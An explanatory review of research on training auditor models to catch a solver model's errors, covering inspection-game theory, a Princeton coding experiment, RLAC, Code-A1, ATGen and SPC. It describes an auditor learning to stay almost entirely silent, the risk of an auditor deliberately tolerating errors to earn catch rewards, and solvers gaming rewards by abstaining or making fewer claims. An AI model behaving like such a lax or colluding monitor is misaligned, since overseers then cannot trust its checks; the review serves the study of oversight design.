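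An auditor trained one round at a time isn't a leader in Andreozzi's sense, because its training doesn't account for how the solver will respond. The danger would be greater with an auditor that could plan over many rounds and hold back so that the solver keeps making errors for it to catch.

### How people play the game

Rauhut ran the best-documented laboratory test and described it in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) and, with Junker, in the paper on bounded decision-making. In the test, 196 students in Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one person, and received 10 points if that person had stolen. The penalty for an inspected thief was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the rest. Some participants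 started with the low penalty and the others with the high one.

At equilibrium, the theft rate should equal the inspector's cost divided by the reward, which is 5/10 whatever the penalty. The inspection rate should equal the thief's gain divided by the penalty, so it falls from 5/6 to 5/25 as the penalty rises. The ranges below cover the middle half of the results from individual rounds.

| | Predicted | Group that started with the low penalty | Group that started with the high penalty |
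|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The paradox was only partly confirmed. Inspectors checked less often when the penalty rose, but the drop was much smaller than predicted, and theft fell too. In an early analysis of the data, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the high penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15, compared with a predicted fall in inspection of 63 points.

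*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the effect of inspectors' rewards in a second experiment, with 200 participants. Larger rewards reduced theft, as the equilibrium predicts. They also led to more inspections, although the equilibrium predicts no change in the inspection rate. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'.

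*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who broke a rule with bonuses for people who kept it. Standard theory predicted that in this game fines would deter violations and bonuses would increase them. This fits the formulas above if the inspecting authority collects the fine and pays the bonus, because a fine then makes a catch more valuable to the inspector, and a bonus makes it more expensive to inspect somebody who has behaved well. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

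Rauhut and Junker's simulations suggest that the paradox doesn't require players cleverer than people, and so could apply to a training process that doesn't reason about opponents. Their simulated players knew nothing about their opponents' payoffs. They kept a running average of how often they had met a theft or an inspection, and chose the best response to that average. On average, these players matched the equilibrium, with the penalty changing how often they inspected but not how often they stole. Penalties began to deter theft only when Rauhut and Junker added random noise to the players' decisions, and the results looked most like the human data when about half of each decision was noise.

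Reinforcement learning also adjusts behaviour to past rewards without any theory of the opponent, so the paradox could well appear in training. Its strength should depend on how closely the models follow their rewards. If training is noisy or incomplete, penalties might keep some of the deterrent effect they have on people.

### Paying for catches or for vigilance

If catches become rare when an auditor does its job well, the principal could reward something else. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, studied the choice of what to reward for human organisations that audit AI companies. An auditor can spend 1 unit on good tools and detect 60% of unsafe companies, or spend nothing and detect none. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but the companies know which kind they face before they decide whether to develop their systems safely.

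Under what Bova and colleagues call "adversarial incentives", the government pays an auditor a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. Companies facing a good auditor behave safely, so the good auditor catches nobody and loses its investment of 1 unit, while the weak auditor loses nothing. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, where players tended to copy more successful ones, auditors stopped investing. Companies remained unsafe when competition pushed them to take risks that were bad for society.

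Under "vigilant incentives", every auditor receives the 1.2 units but has to return them if the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor that deters all unsafe behaviour keeps the payment and comes out 0.2 units ahead, while a weak auditor loses the payment when it misses an unsafe company. Many auditors then invested in better tools. The scheme is more expensive, and it can slow companies down where the risks are low.

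The comparison is a little unfair to bounties. With a 60% detection rate, a bounty of 1.2 is worth 0.72 on average, which doesn't cover the investment of 1 even if every company is unsafe. But a bigger bounty wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because an auditor that deterred every company from being unsafe would still earn nothing from it.

The lesson doesn't transfer directly to the solver and auditor game. In the simple model, where the auditor doesn't move first, a penalty for each missed error has the same effect as an equal increase in the reward for a catch, because both widen the difference in payoff between auditing a wrong answer and letting it through. Replacing a catch reward of 3 with a penalty of 3 for each miss would leave the good-behaviour rate at 70%.

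The two schemes differ when the auditor can commit to an audit rate in advance. With only the catch reward of 3, an auditor that held its rate just below 25% would earn about 0.7 points per round from a solver that always cut corners. With only the penalty for misses, it would lose about 2.3 points per round at that rate, but only 0.3 if it audited slightly more and kept the solver honest. Penalizing misses is therefore safer if there is any chance that the auditor will learn to encourage errors. However, someone has to find the misses before they can be penalized, as with the solver's hidden errors.

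A small reward for leaving correct answers alone, like the one in the default coding profile, isn't enough, because an auditor can earn it without looking at the code.

### When the auditor reads the answer

The auditor in the simple model audits right and wrong answers at the same rate. A real auditor reads the answer and can concentrate on suspicious ones, so auditing stays worthwhile at much lower error rates. For example, a warning sign might appear in 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 10% of answers are wrong, about 64% of those with the warning sign are wrong, which is above the 60% that makes an audit worthwhile under the example rewards. The auditor should keep auditing suspicious answers until the overall error rate falls to about 9%, whereas without the warning sign it should stop at 60%.

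A good enough solver would still make even suspicious answers not worth auditing, but it would have to reach a much higher standard first. In this example, improving the auditor's skill raises the good-behaviour rate from 40% to about 91%, a larger increase than tripling the catch reward produces. A principal with a lazy auditor might do better to improve its skill than to adjust its rewards.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their equilibrium no longer applies when the auditor screens answers and that the new game needs its own analysis. They work out only the solver's side. The solver is deterred by the difference between how often its wrong answers and its right answers lead to a penalty, so an auditor that mostly flagged right answers could make things worse.

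The simple model still describes a real problem, because an auditor can fail to use the information it has. A language model processes every answer it receives, so an idle auditor is one that has learned to decline regardless of what the answer contains. This happened in the coding experiments under the default rewards.

### Cycles, and the case for changing the rewards

Even where the mixed equilibrium applies, training may never reach it. Suppose the solver starts at 40% good behaviour and the auditor at 45% auditing, and each adjusts its rate in small steps, at the same speed and in proportion to what it would gain. Because auditing is above 25%, the solver improves until it reaches 60% good behaviour. By then the auditor has cut back to 25%, and it keeps cutting because it is finding too few errors. When auditing reaches 5%, the solver has fallen back to 40% good behaviour. It continues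 down to 20% before the auditor, which is now finding many errors, has increased its auditing enough to stop the decline. Both rates then return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats. If both models take large steps at the same time, the swings grow.

Rauhut and Junker saw similar swings in simulations with 1,000 potential thieves and 1,000 inspectors. Theft and inspection rates averaged close to the equilibrium over 1,000 rounds but kept fluctuating around it, and a little random noise made the swings considerably smaller. Even if an auditor's average effort is close to the equilibrium, the principal may stop training at a moment when the auditor is nearly idle.

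Agarwal and colleagues conclude from this that a controller might be able to keep the solver and auditor near the principal's favourite outcome, good behaviour with hardly any auditing, by changing the rewards during training. That outcome isn't an equilibrium, but models change gradually, so a pair that reaches it won't leave at once. The controller could, for instance, raise the catch reward when auditing declines and lower it again when false positives build up.

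The formulas assume that a solver that behaves well is never wrong. Under that assumption, the principal can get close to the ideal by choosing extreme rewards. A catch reward of 20 and a penalty gap of 10, for example, give 94% good behaviour and an audit rate of 5%. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a solver that makes honest mistakes, and they find that a large enough catch reward then makes it worthwhile to audit every answer, however well the solver behaves.

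With the other example rewards unchanged and a judge that is always correct, that point comes at a catch reward of 2 for a solver that makes honest mistakes on 40% of tasks, 11 for one that makes them on 10%, and 119 for one that makes them on 1%. This seems a better argument for changing the rewards than the cycles are, because the right catch reward depends on the solver's ability, which training is supposed to improve. If the principal set the catch reward just under 2 to suit the weakest of these solvers and kept it there as the solver improved, a solver that could get 99% of its answers right would have reason to settle at about 60%.

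## What happened when language models were trained this way?

Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a small coding model, changing the rewards during training. By the end of the main run, the solver submitted fewer than half as many wrong programs as at the start. Most of the improvement came from declining tasks it would have failed, and only a little from writing better code. A controller picked new rewards throughout the run, but the results don't show that its choices mattered.

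### The set-up

The solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba. It has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and it failed most of the tasks at first. The training set had 3,609 Python problems, nine in ten of them from APPS, a public collection of exercises and contest problems.

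The solver had instructions to return a fixed abstention marker if it couldn't produce a reliable solution, and the auditor could decline with the same marker. The judge allowed a program one second per test, so correct but slow code could count as wrong.

Both models learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. The solver wrote eight outputs for each task, and GRPO compared each output's reward with the group's average. It then made outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

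How many errors the auditor catches affects what the solver learns from the same outputs. Suppose that two of the eight outputs are correct programs, five are wrong programs and one is an abstention, which earns 0.1 under the default profile. If the auditor catches all five errors, the average reward is about −0.36. The abstention earns more than that, so the solver becomes more likely to abstain on such tasks. If the auditor misses all five, the average is about 0.33, and the solver becomes less likely to abstain.

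The auditor learned in the same way, from eight responses to a single program. Each round of training began with a choice of reward profile. The solver then trained for 75 steps, and the auditor for the next 75. After that, a test on held-out tasks measured the pair's average principal value. The main run had 80 rounds.

### How the controller picked the rewards

The controller treated the choice of profile as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing eight machines with unknown payouts has to divide the plays between those that have paid well and those that still need trying. In the coding game, the machines were the default profile and its seven variations, and the payout was the principal value at the end of the round.

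Agarwal and colleagues used a method called Thompson sampling. The controller kept a running average of the scores that followed each profile. Before each round it drew a random number for every profile from a bell curve centred on that profile's average, and it chose the profile with the highest number. The standard deviation of the curve was

σ / √(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of times the controller had used the profile and σ was 0.55. Little-used profiles therefore had wide curves, which gave them a better chance of another try. Because the solver and auditor kept changing, old scores became less informative, so the controller reduced the weight of every past use by 10% after each round.

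A toy version of the game, in which two very small networks received only a noisy estimate of each task's difficulty, helped motivate this choice. Several bandit methods ended with similar principal values, but Thompson sampling reached that level sooner.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied the length of the rounds in the coding game while keeping total training about the same. Using 40 longer rounds instead of 80 produced a better final pair, and using 160 shorter rounds produced a worse one. They ran each schedule only once, so the result is only suggestive. But it makes sense, because a score is poor evidence about a profile that the models have had little time to adapt to.

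### Fewer wrong programs

The main comparison used eight outputs for each of 200 held-out tasks. Agarwal and colleagues call any submitted program that fails the reference tests a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of hallucinations among all outputs, including abstentions. It was 61.9% at the start of the main run.

| Run | Solver's rewards | Auditor | Hallucination rate at the end |
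|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | The controller picks one of eight profiles each round | In training | 28.6% |
| Fixed default | The default profile throughout | In training | 59.8% |
| Fixed binary | 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | In training, with rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | None | 62.2% |

The final rate in the main run was 52% below that of the best baseline. Hazan's companion post gives an earlier figure of roughly 32% for the held-out tasks, but in the latest version of the paper, 32% is the reduction on a separate benchmark.

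The solver that trained alone received 150 steps per round, twice as many as the solvers with auditors, so the main run's advantage didn't come from extra solver training. It also improved on the training tasks, but the improvement didn't carry over to held-out tasks, where its share of correct attempts peaked at round 4 and then stayed roughly flat.

The baselines' rewards easily explain their weak results. Two baselines gave the solver nothing for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer. The third, the fixed default profile, gave 0.1 for abstaining, but also 0.1 for an error the auditor missed, and its auditor soon stopped looking for errors. Because no baseline gave the solver a lasting reason to abstain, the comparison can't separate the benefit of changing the rewards from the benefit of making abstention worthwhile.

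### What the solver learned

A solver can reduce its errors by declining tasks at random, but this would be of little use. To test for this, Agarwal and colleagues blocked the abstention marker in the final solver, forcing it to attempt every task. It got 86% of the held-out tasks it would normally have declined wrong, compared with 58% of all held-out tasks, which suggests that it had learned to recognise many of the tasks it was likely to fail.

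These figures also show roughly where the improvement came from, and most of it clearly came from abstention. The hallucination rate was 61.9% at the start, and the final solver failed 58% of the tasks when it had to attempt them all, so better programming accounts for about 4 percentage points. Allowing it to decline tasks reduced the rate from 58% to 28.6%, another 29 points. Since it would have failed 86% of the tasks it declined, it must have declined about a third of all tasks and given up about five right answers per hundred tasks. These estimates are approximate because the failure and hallucination rates don't count outputs in quite the same way.

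Agarwal and colleagues report that the auditor caught fewer bugs as the main run went on, and they attribute the higher principal value to the solver's choices about when to answer.

The solver's caution partly carried over to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. On 400 of the benchmark's tasks, the solver's hallucination rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for the solver from the fixed binary run and 85.25% for the original model. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the solver to answer every task, it failed 99% of those it would have declined and 85% overall, so it was cautious about the right tasks. By the same rough arithmetic as before, it normally declined a little under 30% of the tasks, and about four in five of the programs it did submit were wrong, so it should have declined many more.

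The main run did worse on other measures. Its solver solved fewer LiveCodeBench tasks than the fixed binary solver. The pair's average principal value was also lower than that of the original model, the fixed binary pair and the solver trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues say this happened because the solver abstained much more often, and that the balance it had learned between answering and declining didn't suit the new tasks.

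That explanation seems incomplete. If 99% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, the solver gave up very few right answers by abstaining. An abstention also scores better than a wrong answer unless the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, so abstaining could have lowered the score only if the auditors were catching most errors. If they weren't, the main run's auditor must have done worse than the others. Either way, the lower score depends heavily on the auditors and on the generous 0.5 for a caught error. A principal who mainly wanted to avoid wrong code would still prefer the main run's solver.

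### Why one auditor fell silent

Under the fixed default profile, the auditor almost stopped flagging programs. At round 46 it declined to flag 99.7% of the programs it saw, and the pair's average principal value was −0.166. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a real case of the problem their theory describes, in which a better solver leaves the auditor too few errors to catch.

But many of the programs written for the held-out tasks were still wrong, so an auditor that wrote good tests would have had plenty of errors to catch. When the auditor is idle, the average principal value is roughly the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the value of −0.166 at round 46 implies that about 58% of the programs were wrong. At the end of the run, 59.8% were wrong.

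The penalty for invalid tests is a more likely cause. Suppose that 60% of programs are wrong, and that the auditor's valid tests expose half of the bugs and never raise a false alarm. Under the default profile, a valid test earns about 0.26 points on average, silence earns 0.02, and an invalid test loses 2. The auditor therefore does better to stay silent if more than about one test in ten is invalid. Even if its valid tests exposed every bug, the limit would be only about 22%. A small model could easily exceed these limits when writing a one-line test for a contest problem.

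The other runs fit this explanation. The run with the fixed binary profile had no penalties, and its auditor stayed active. In the main run, the controller spent 31 of the 80 rounds on the three profiles that reduce the penalty for an invalid test to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Two of those profiles also penalize silence about a wrong answer.

GRPO makes it hard for an auditor that almost always abstains to start writing tests again. If all eight of its responses to a program are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so there is no better response to reinforce. At an abstention rate of 99.7%, only about one group of eight responses in 40 contains a test. In the simple theoretical model, an auditor that has stopped auditing starts again once errors become common. Errors were common for the trained auditor too, but it wrote so few tests that GRPO had almost no chance to reward it for catching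 them.

Agarwal and colleagues' explanation may still be partly right. The solver may have made fewer errors on the tasks used to train the auditor than on the held-out ones. If so, the shortage of errors and the penalty for invalid tests could together have led the auditor to stay silent. Repeating the run with a smaller penalty and no other change would help show which mattered more.

### Abstention can take over

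The solver can get stuck in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues trained another solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining. By the end of training, it declined 97.5% of the held-out tasks, solved 1.5% and got 1% wrong. It declined all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks.

This behaviour doesn't earn the most reward on average. The solver should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 10%, and even the original model could solve far more than 1.5% of the tasks.

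The collapse probably comes from how GRPO compares outputs. In its standard form, GRPO divides each output's difference from the average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven programs fail and the eighth output is an abstention, the abstention is the only output above average. Training then reinforces it as strongly as it would a single right answer among seven failures, although its reward is a tenth as large. This happens often when the training set is full of hard problems, and the solver can start abstaining on easier ones too. Once all eight outputs for a task are abstentions, the solver learns nothing more from that task.

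Agarwal and colleagues cite three other papers from 2026 in which fixed rewards for abstention can lead models to refuse almost always. The proposed remedies adjust the rewards during training or account for what the model can do.

Results can be just as unreliable when models get no reward for admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The model already sometimes admitted when an attempt had failed. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged these admissions.

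Twenty runs of the same training procedure produced final models that were fairly similar at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49% of them. But the share of failures that the models admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%.

Tiny differences in training changed the outcome. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics, and the admission rate varied from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another, they restarted training several times from the same halfway point with different random sampling, and in the most variable case the rate ranged from 11.2% to 88%. Admission rates also varied widely among models with 7 billion parameters, the size used at Princeton, although puzzle-solving also varied more among those models.

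Admitting failure after an attempt differs from declining beforehand, and the Princeton solver did receive a reward for declining, which should make its behaviour more predictable. Feng and colleagues found that when training gave no rule for using a polite phrase, it appeared in anywhere from none to 90% of a model's answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

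The default Princeton profile gives much weaker guidance than that, because when the auditor is silent, its rewards favour neither guessing nor declining on a task the solver can't solve. Another run with the same fixed profile might therefore end with the solver declining much more or less often.

Agarwal and colleagues trained each system in the main comparison only once. Their confidence intervals account for the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of tasks, but not for variation between training runs. The fall from 61.9% to 28.6% is large and persisted over many rounds, so chance seems unlikely to explain all of it. Smaller differences between the systems deserve little weight.

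Feng and colleagues also made admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed answers that were in the right format. With this penalty, the smaller models solved somewhat fewer puzzles and the larger ones slightly more. The Princeton runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so adding a similar one might make the solver's abstentions more predictable.

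### How much the auditor contributed

Agarwal and colleagues also tested 64 pairings of solvers and auditors from different stages of the main run. A few of them show the pattern. The numbers are average principal values on the held-out tasks.

| | Starting auditor | Auditor from round 22 | Final auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting solver | −0.053 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| Final solver | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.213 |

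Most of the gain came from the solver. Replacing the starting solver with the final one, while keeping the starting auditor, added 0.23. Then replacing the starting auditor with the final one added only 0.04 more. The auditors' average performance across all eight solvers improved quickly until round 22 and did not improve after that. Each combination had only 400 test outputs, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

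The auditor may still have mattered more during training than these pairings suggest, because the pairings measure only how useful each auditor is once training is over. The solver learned to decline from penalties, many of which depended on the auditor's catches, and it keeps what it learned when its auditor changes. The solver also did well with auditors from many stages of training, which is some evidence that it hadn't merely learned to exploit one particular auditor.

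In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained the same kind of solver with an auditor of 3 billion parameters, less than half the solver's size. The pair reached an average principal value of 0.17, a second case in which training with changing rewards ended with a positive score. This doesn't show that the smaller auditor was good at finding errors, because the main run's solver scored 0.176 when paired with an auditor taken from the very start of training. Still, the result is encouraging for those who hope that a smaller auditor could help oversee a more capable solver.

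The auditor's feedback was also of limited use in repairing programs. When Agarwal and colleagues let the main run's solver revise its programs after seeing the feedback, it corrected 10 wrong programs and broke 13 right ones. The fixed binary pair did better, correcting 15 and breaking 4, although its solver had been less accurate on the first attempt. The main run's result suggests that the principal's 0.5 for a caught error is too high for that pair, though a stronger programmer might make better use of the same tests.

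### Did the controller choose well?

The controller seems to have chosen profiles almost at random. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, which is more even than 80 purely random choices would usually be. Its final estimates of the profiles' values ranged from 0.260 to 0.278. The random draws it used to choose between them had standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.5, so a difference of less than 0.02 had almost no influence on its choices.

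More rounds wouldn't have solved this, because the controller discounted old scores and so never had the equivalent of more than ten past uses to learn from. Even a profile it used in every round would have kept a standard deviation of about 0.17.

The estimates were probably so close because each score reflected everything the two models had learned so far, and the latest profile had only one round to affect it. Over a whole run, the choice of profile does matter. The default had the third-highest estimate in the main run, but the run that used only the default ended with a silent auditor and a negative score.

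A commenter on Hazan's companion post asked why the default profile was a strong baseline. The controller kept drawing different profiles, so the commenter suggested that a weighted average of them would be more informative. Hazan replied that the baselines had the same amount of training as the main run, and that one of them used the controller's most popular profile. He called the average a good suggestion but doubted it would change the results. He argued that even if the average performed well, that would support the method, because finding the average requires running the controller.

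The figures in the latest version of the paper weaken this reply. The default was the second least used profile, with 9 rounds. Because the controller used all eight profiles about equally, weighting them equally would give nearly the same average without running the controller. The table compares the default with the average weighted by actual use.

| | Default profile | Average over the main run |
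|---|---|---|
| Solver's reward for abstention | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Solver's reward for an error the auditor misses | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Solver's reward for an error the auditor catches | −1.00 | −1.02 |
| Chance of being right above which an unaudited solver should answer | 0% | 16% |
| Auditor's penalty for an invalid test | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| Auditor's penalty for silence about a wrong answer | 0 | 0.07 |

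The average rewards give the solver a reason to decline its least promising tasks even when nobody is checking, and they slightly reduce the auditor's incentive to stay silent. The fixed default run went wrong in these two places, so a single fixed profile with the average rewards might have produced much of the improvement.

Switching between profiles could also have an advantage over using their average. Under the average rewards, an abstention always earns more than an error that the auditor misses. On tasks where every program fails and the auditor misses the errors, GRPO would keep reinforcing abstention, much as it did in the run that collapsed. In the main run, the controller used the "lenient_solver_catch" profile, which rewards a missed error more than an abstention, for 11 rounds. Those rounds may have pushed the solver back towards answering before it settled into abstaining. If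 so, the benefit came from varying the rewards, and a random schedule might have worked as well as the controller.

None of the baselines used the average profile or switched between profiles at random. Both would take fairly little compute to test, since each fixed-profile run took about 12 hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

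## How have other systems rewarded a model for finding another's errors?

The Princeton auditor could stay silent, and under the default rewards it learned to do so almost every time. Most other systems that reward a model for finding errors require it to name a flaw, write a test or give a verdict on every answer, though it can still become inaccurate. These systems differ mainly in what confirms an alleged error and how much reward the auditor loses for a false alarm.

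### One accusation per answer

Checking a long answer in full takes a lot of work. An eight-sentence biography can contain more than 30 factual claims, and a program might fail on any of endlessly many inputs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an auditor to pick out the one thing most likely to be wrong, and the judge checks only that. The paper calls the solver a generator, the auditor a critic and the judge an external validator.

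For a biography, the auditor names a sentence and a false claim that the sentence supposedly makes. The judge first checks that the sentence makes the claim, so that the auditor can't earn a reward by inventing a falsehood and attributing it to the solver. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the auditor receives 1 and the solver 0. Otherwise the solver receives 1 and the auditor 0. Under its instructions, the auditor must name exactly one error, even in a flawless biography, and it receives no further penalty for a false alarm.

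The mathematics starts from a stricter goal. Let R(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if answer *a* to task *s* passes check *c*, and 0 if it fails. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every check, which means that the lowest value of R over all checks is 1. Nobody can run every check, so the auditor searches for one that fails. The training objective is

max over solvers, min over auditors, of the average of R(*s*, *a*, *c*).

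The solver trains to raise this average and the auditor trains to lower it. If the auditor found a failing check whenever one existed, only fully correct answers would earn a reward. But an answer with one false claim would earn no more than an answer with ten. A weaker auditor gives more gradual feedback. If it picked one of 30 claims at random, the solver would average 0.67 with ten false claims and 0.97 with one, so removing only some of the errors would still raise its average.

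Requiring the auditor to make an accusation also removes its incentive to stop looking for errors, even when the solver is nearly perfect and leaves it little to learn from. The drawback is that an accusation no longer implies that an answer is probably wrong. By the 16th round of the biography training, about 60% of the auditor's accusations were against true claims. False accusations are tolerable when an automatic lookup judges them, but they would waste a human expert's time.

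Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. Their main measure was FactScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Training method | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
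| Checking every claim (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that checked every claim, and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence biographies, which contain fewer claims. The reduction in checks is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, because the test covered only 50 people and the RLAC solver also made slightly fewer correct claims. FactScore judged claims in training and also measured accuracy in testing, so its mistakes could inflate the scores of both methods that trained against it.

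With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the solver trained against a fixed auditor had a slightly higher FactScore than the one trained with RLAC, 0.825 compared with 0.817. It did this by making fewer claims, about 21.5 per biography compared with 26.4 for RLAC, and it made fewer correct claims than the model had before training. Making fewer claims is the closest a biography writer can come to abstaining, and nothing in the reward discourages it. The fixed auditor also became worse at finding the solver's errors, as the share of its accusations that concerned true claims rose to about 81%. A reliable judge mattered even more, since replacing its verdicts with random ones lowered FactScore to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

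For code, the auditor supplies only an input. The judge runs the solver's program and a reference program on it, and confirms a bug if their outputs differ. RLAC raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model used at Princeton, from 55.1 to 56.6, while a method that ran every available test reached 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training and the other method ran 7.86 million, partly because RLAC used only 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 problems.

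Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for a fixed auditor but stayed above 39% for the trained one. Training the auditor had little effect on the solver, which scored 92.1% on HumanEval with the fixed auditor and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two out of 164 programming problems.

### Coders and testers

An auditor that writes both the input and the expected output of a test can easily cheat by giving a wrong output. For example, every correct program will fail a test that expects the average of 2 and 4 to be 4. An auditor can also make such mistakes unintentionally. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) found that models can produce inputs that break a program but struggle to work out the right output. Rewarding the auditor for making programs fail would therefore reinforce its own errors.

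*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a reference program. The auditor reads the solver's program and must write exactly five tests. The system runs each input through the reference program and discards tests that crash or repeat one another. If an expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference program's output before testing the solver's program, so the auditor's mistake never reduces the solver's reward.

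When a problem first comes up, the auditor's reward is

½ × (share of valid tests) + ½ × (share of tests that the solver's program fails).

If four of the five expected outputs are right and the program fails two of the five tests after correction, the auditor receives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Each wrong expected output lowers the reward by 0.1. Five valid but trivial tests earn 0.5, so the auditor always gets something for honest work, even when the program has no bugs.

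Later in training, the second half of the reward compares the new tests with a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs failed. The auditor earns more if its new tests are harder than the stored ones. The solver's reward is the average of its pass rates on the new and stored tests, which discourages it from bringing back old bugs.

Wang and colleagues varied the balance between the two halves of the auditor's reward, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored the auditor by multiplying the share of its tests that were correct by the share of planted bugs that its tests detected. Equal weights gave a score of 7.14%. With no reward for validity, the score was 3.94%, barely above the untrained model's 3.63%. With a reward for validity alone, the auditor ended up writing trivial tests.

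In another version of the game, the auditor gave only inputs, as in RLAC. The solver learned almost as well, because the reference program could supply the outputs, but the auditor's score fell to 2.43%. RLAC's simpler flags may therefore work well for training a solver but poorly for training an auditor that must later work without a reference program.

It also matters that the coder and the tester are separate models. Wang and colleagues argue that a single model in both roles would write itself easy tests, because its gains as a coder would offset its losses as a tester. Earlier systems avoided this by hiding the program from the tester, but the tests then became generic. In Code-A1, hiding the program lowered the coder's average benchmark score from 56.95 to 55.00.

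One case shows why reading the program helps. The task was to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero, and an early program passed all the human-written tests despite mishandling repeated sets. The auditor eventually learned to target that bug with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. But the overall gain over training with human-written tests was only 0.7 points for the smallest model and 0.35 for the one with 7 billion parameters.

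*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the auditor. Its reward gives equal weight to stating the correct expected output, exposing a bug and following the required format, but exposing a bug counts only if the expected output is correct. A separate model writes candidate programs, and the system selects wrong ones that pass the auditor's latest test. The auditor therefore keeps training on bugs it has just missed, whereas the Princeton auditor depends on the errors its solver still makes. After training, 36.99% of the 7-billion-parameter version's tests were correct and exposed a bug, compared with 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier system trained on fixed examples.

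Other systems that pair a coder with a tester use similar rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that UTRL rewards tests both for being valid and for telling good programs from bad ones. CURE, the system in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses one model for both roles and deducts a point from a test for each wrong program that passes it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that both systems still rely on reference programs or trusted tests during training. So do Code-A1 and ATGen. These systems reduce the work of writing tests, but someone still has to supply a correct answer to each problem.

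### Errors written on purpose

Trainers can't check a step of mathematical reasoning by running it, as they can with a program, but they can plant errors themselves and so know where the errors are. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to rewrite a correct step from a solution so that it contains a subtle mistake. The auditor then judges whether the step is right. If it catches the error, it receives 1 and the generator loses 1. The rewards are reversed if it misses the error.

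The altered step might still be right, so Chen and colleagues first test it by having a model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. The error writer loses a point for an alteration that does no damage.

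The auditor also sees unaltered steps, and it loses a point for calling one of them wrong, the same penalty as for missing an error. It can instead call a step correct, and it earns a full point when it is right. Always approving is a poor strategy because planted errors keep appearing however good the solvers become.

After two rounds of this training, an auditor with 7 billion parameters improved from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps that people had marked right or wrong. On PRM800K, another such benchmark, it caught 76.9% of wrong steps and accepted 74.8% of right ones. Both tests used equal numbers of right and wrong steps. If only 5% of steps were wrong, about one in seven of the steps the auditor flagged would be wrong.

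In the second round, the updated error writer fooled the updated auditor only 13.2% of the time. Training on those games lowered the auditor's score from 76.8% to 72.0%, so a supply of errors isn't enough if the auditor already catches nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues then matched the same error writer with the older auditor, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and training on the resulting data produced the final score of 77.7%.

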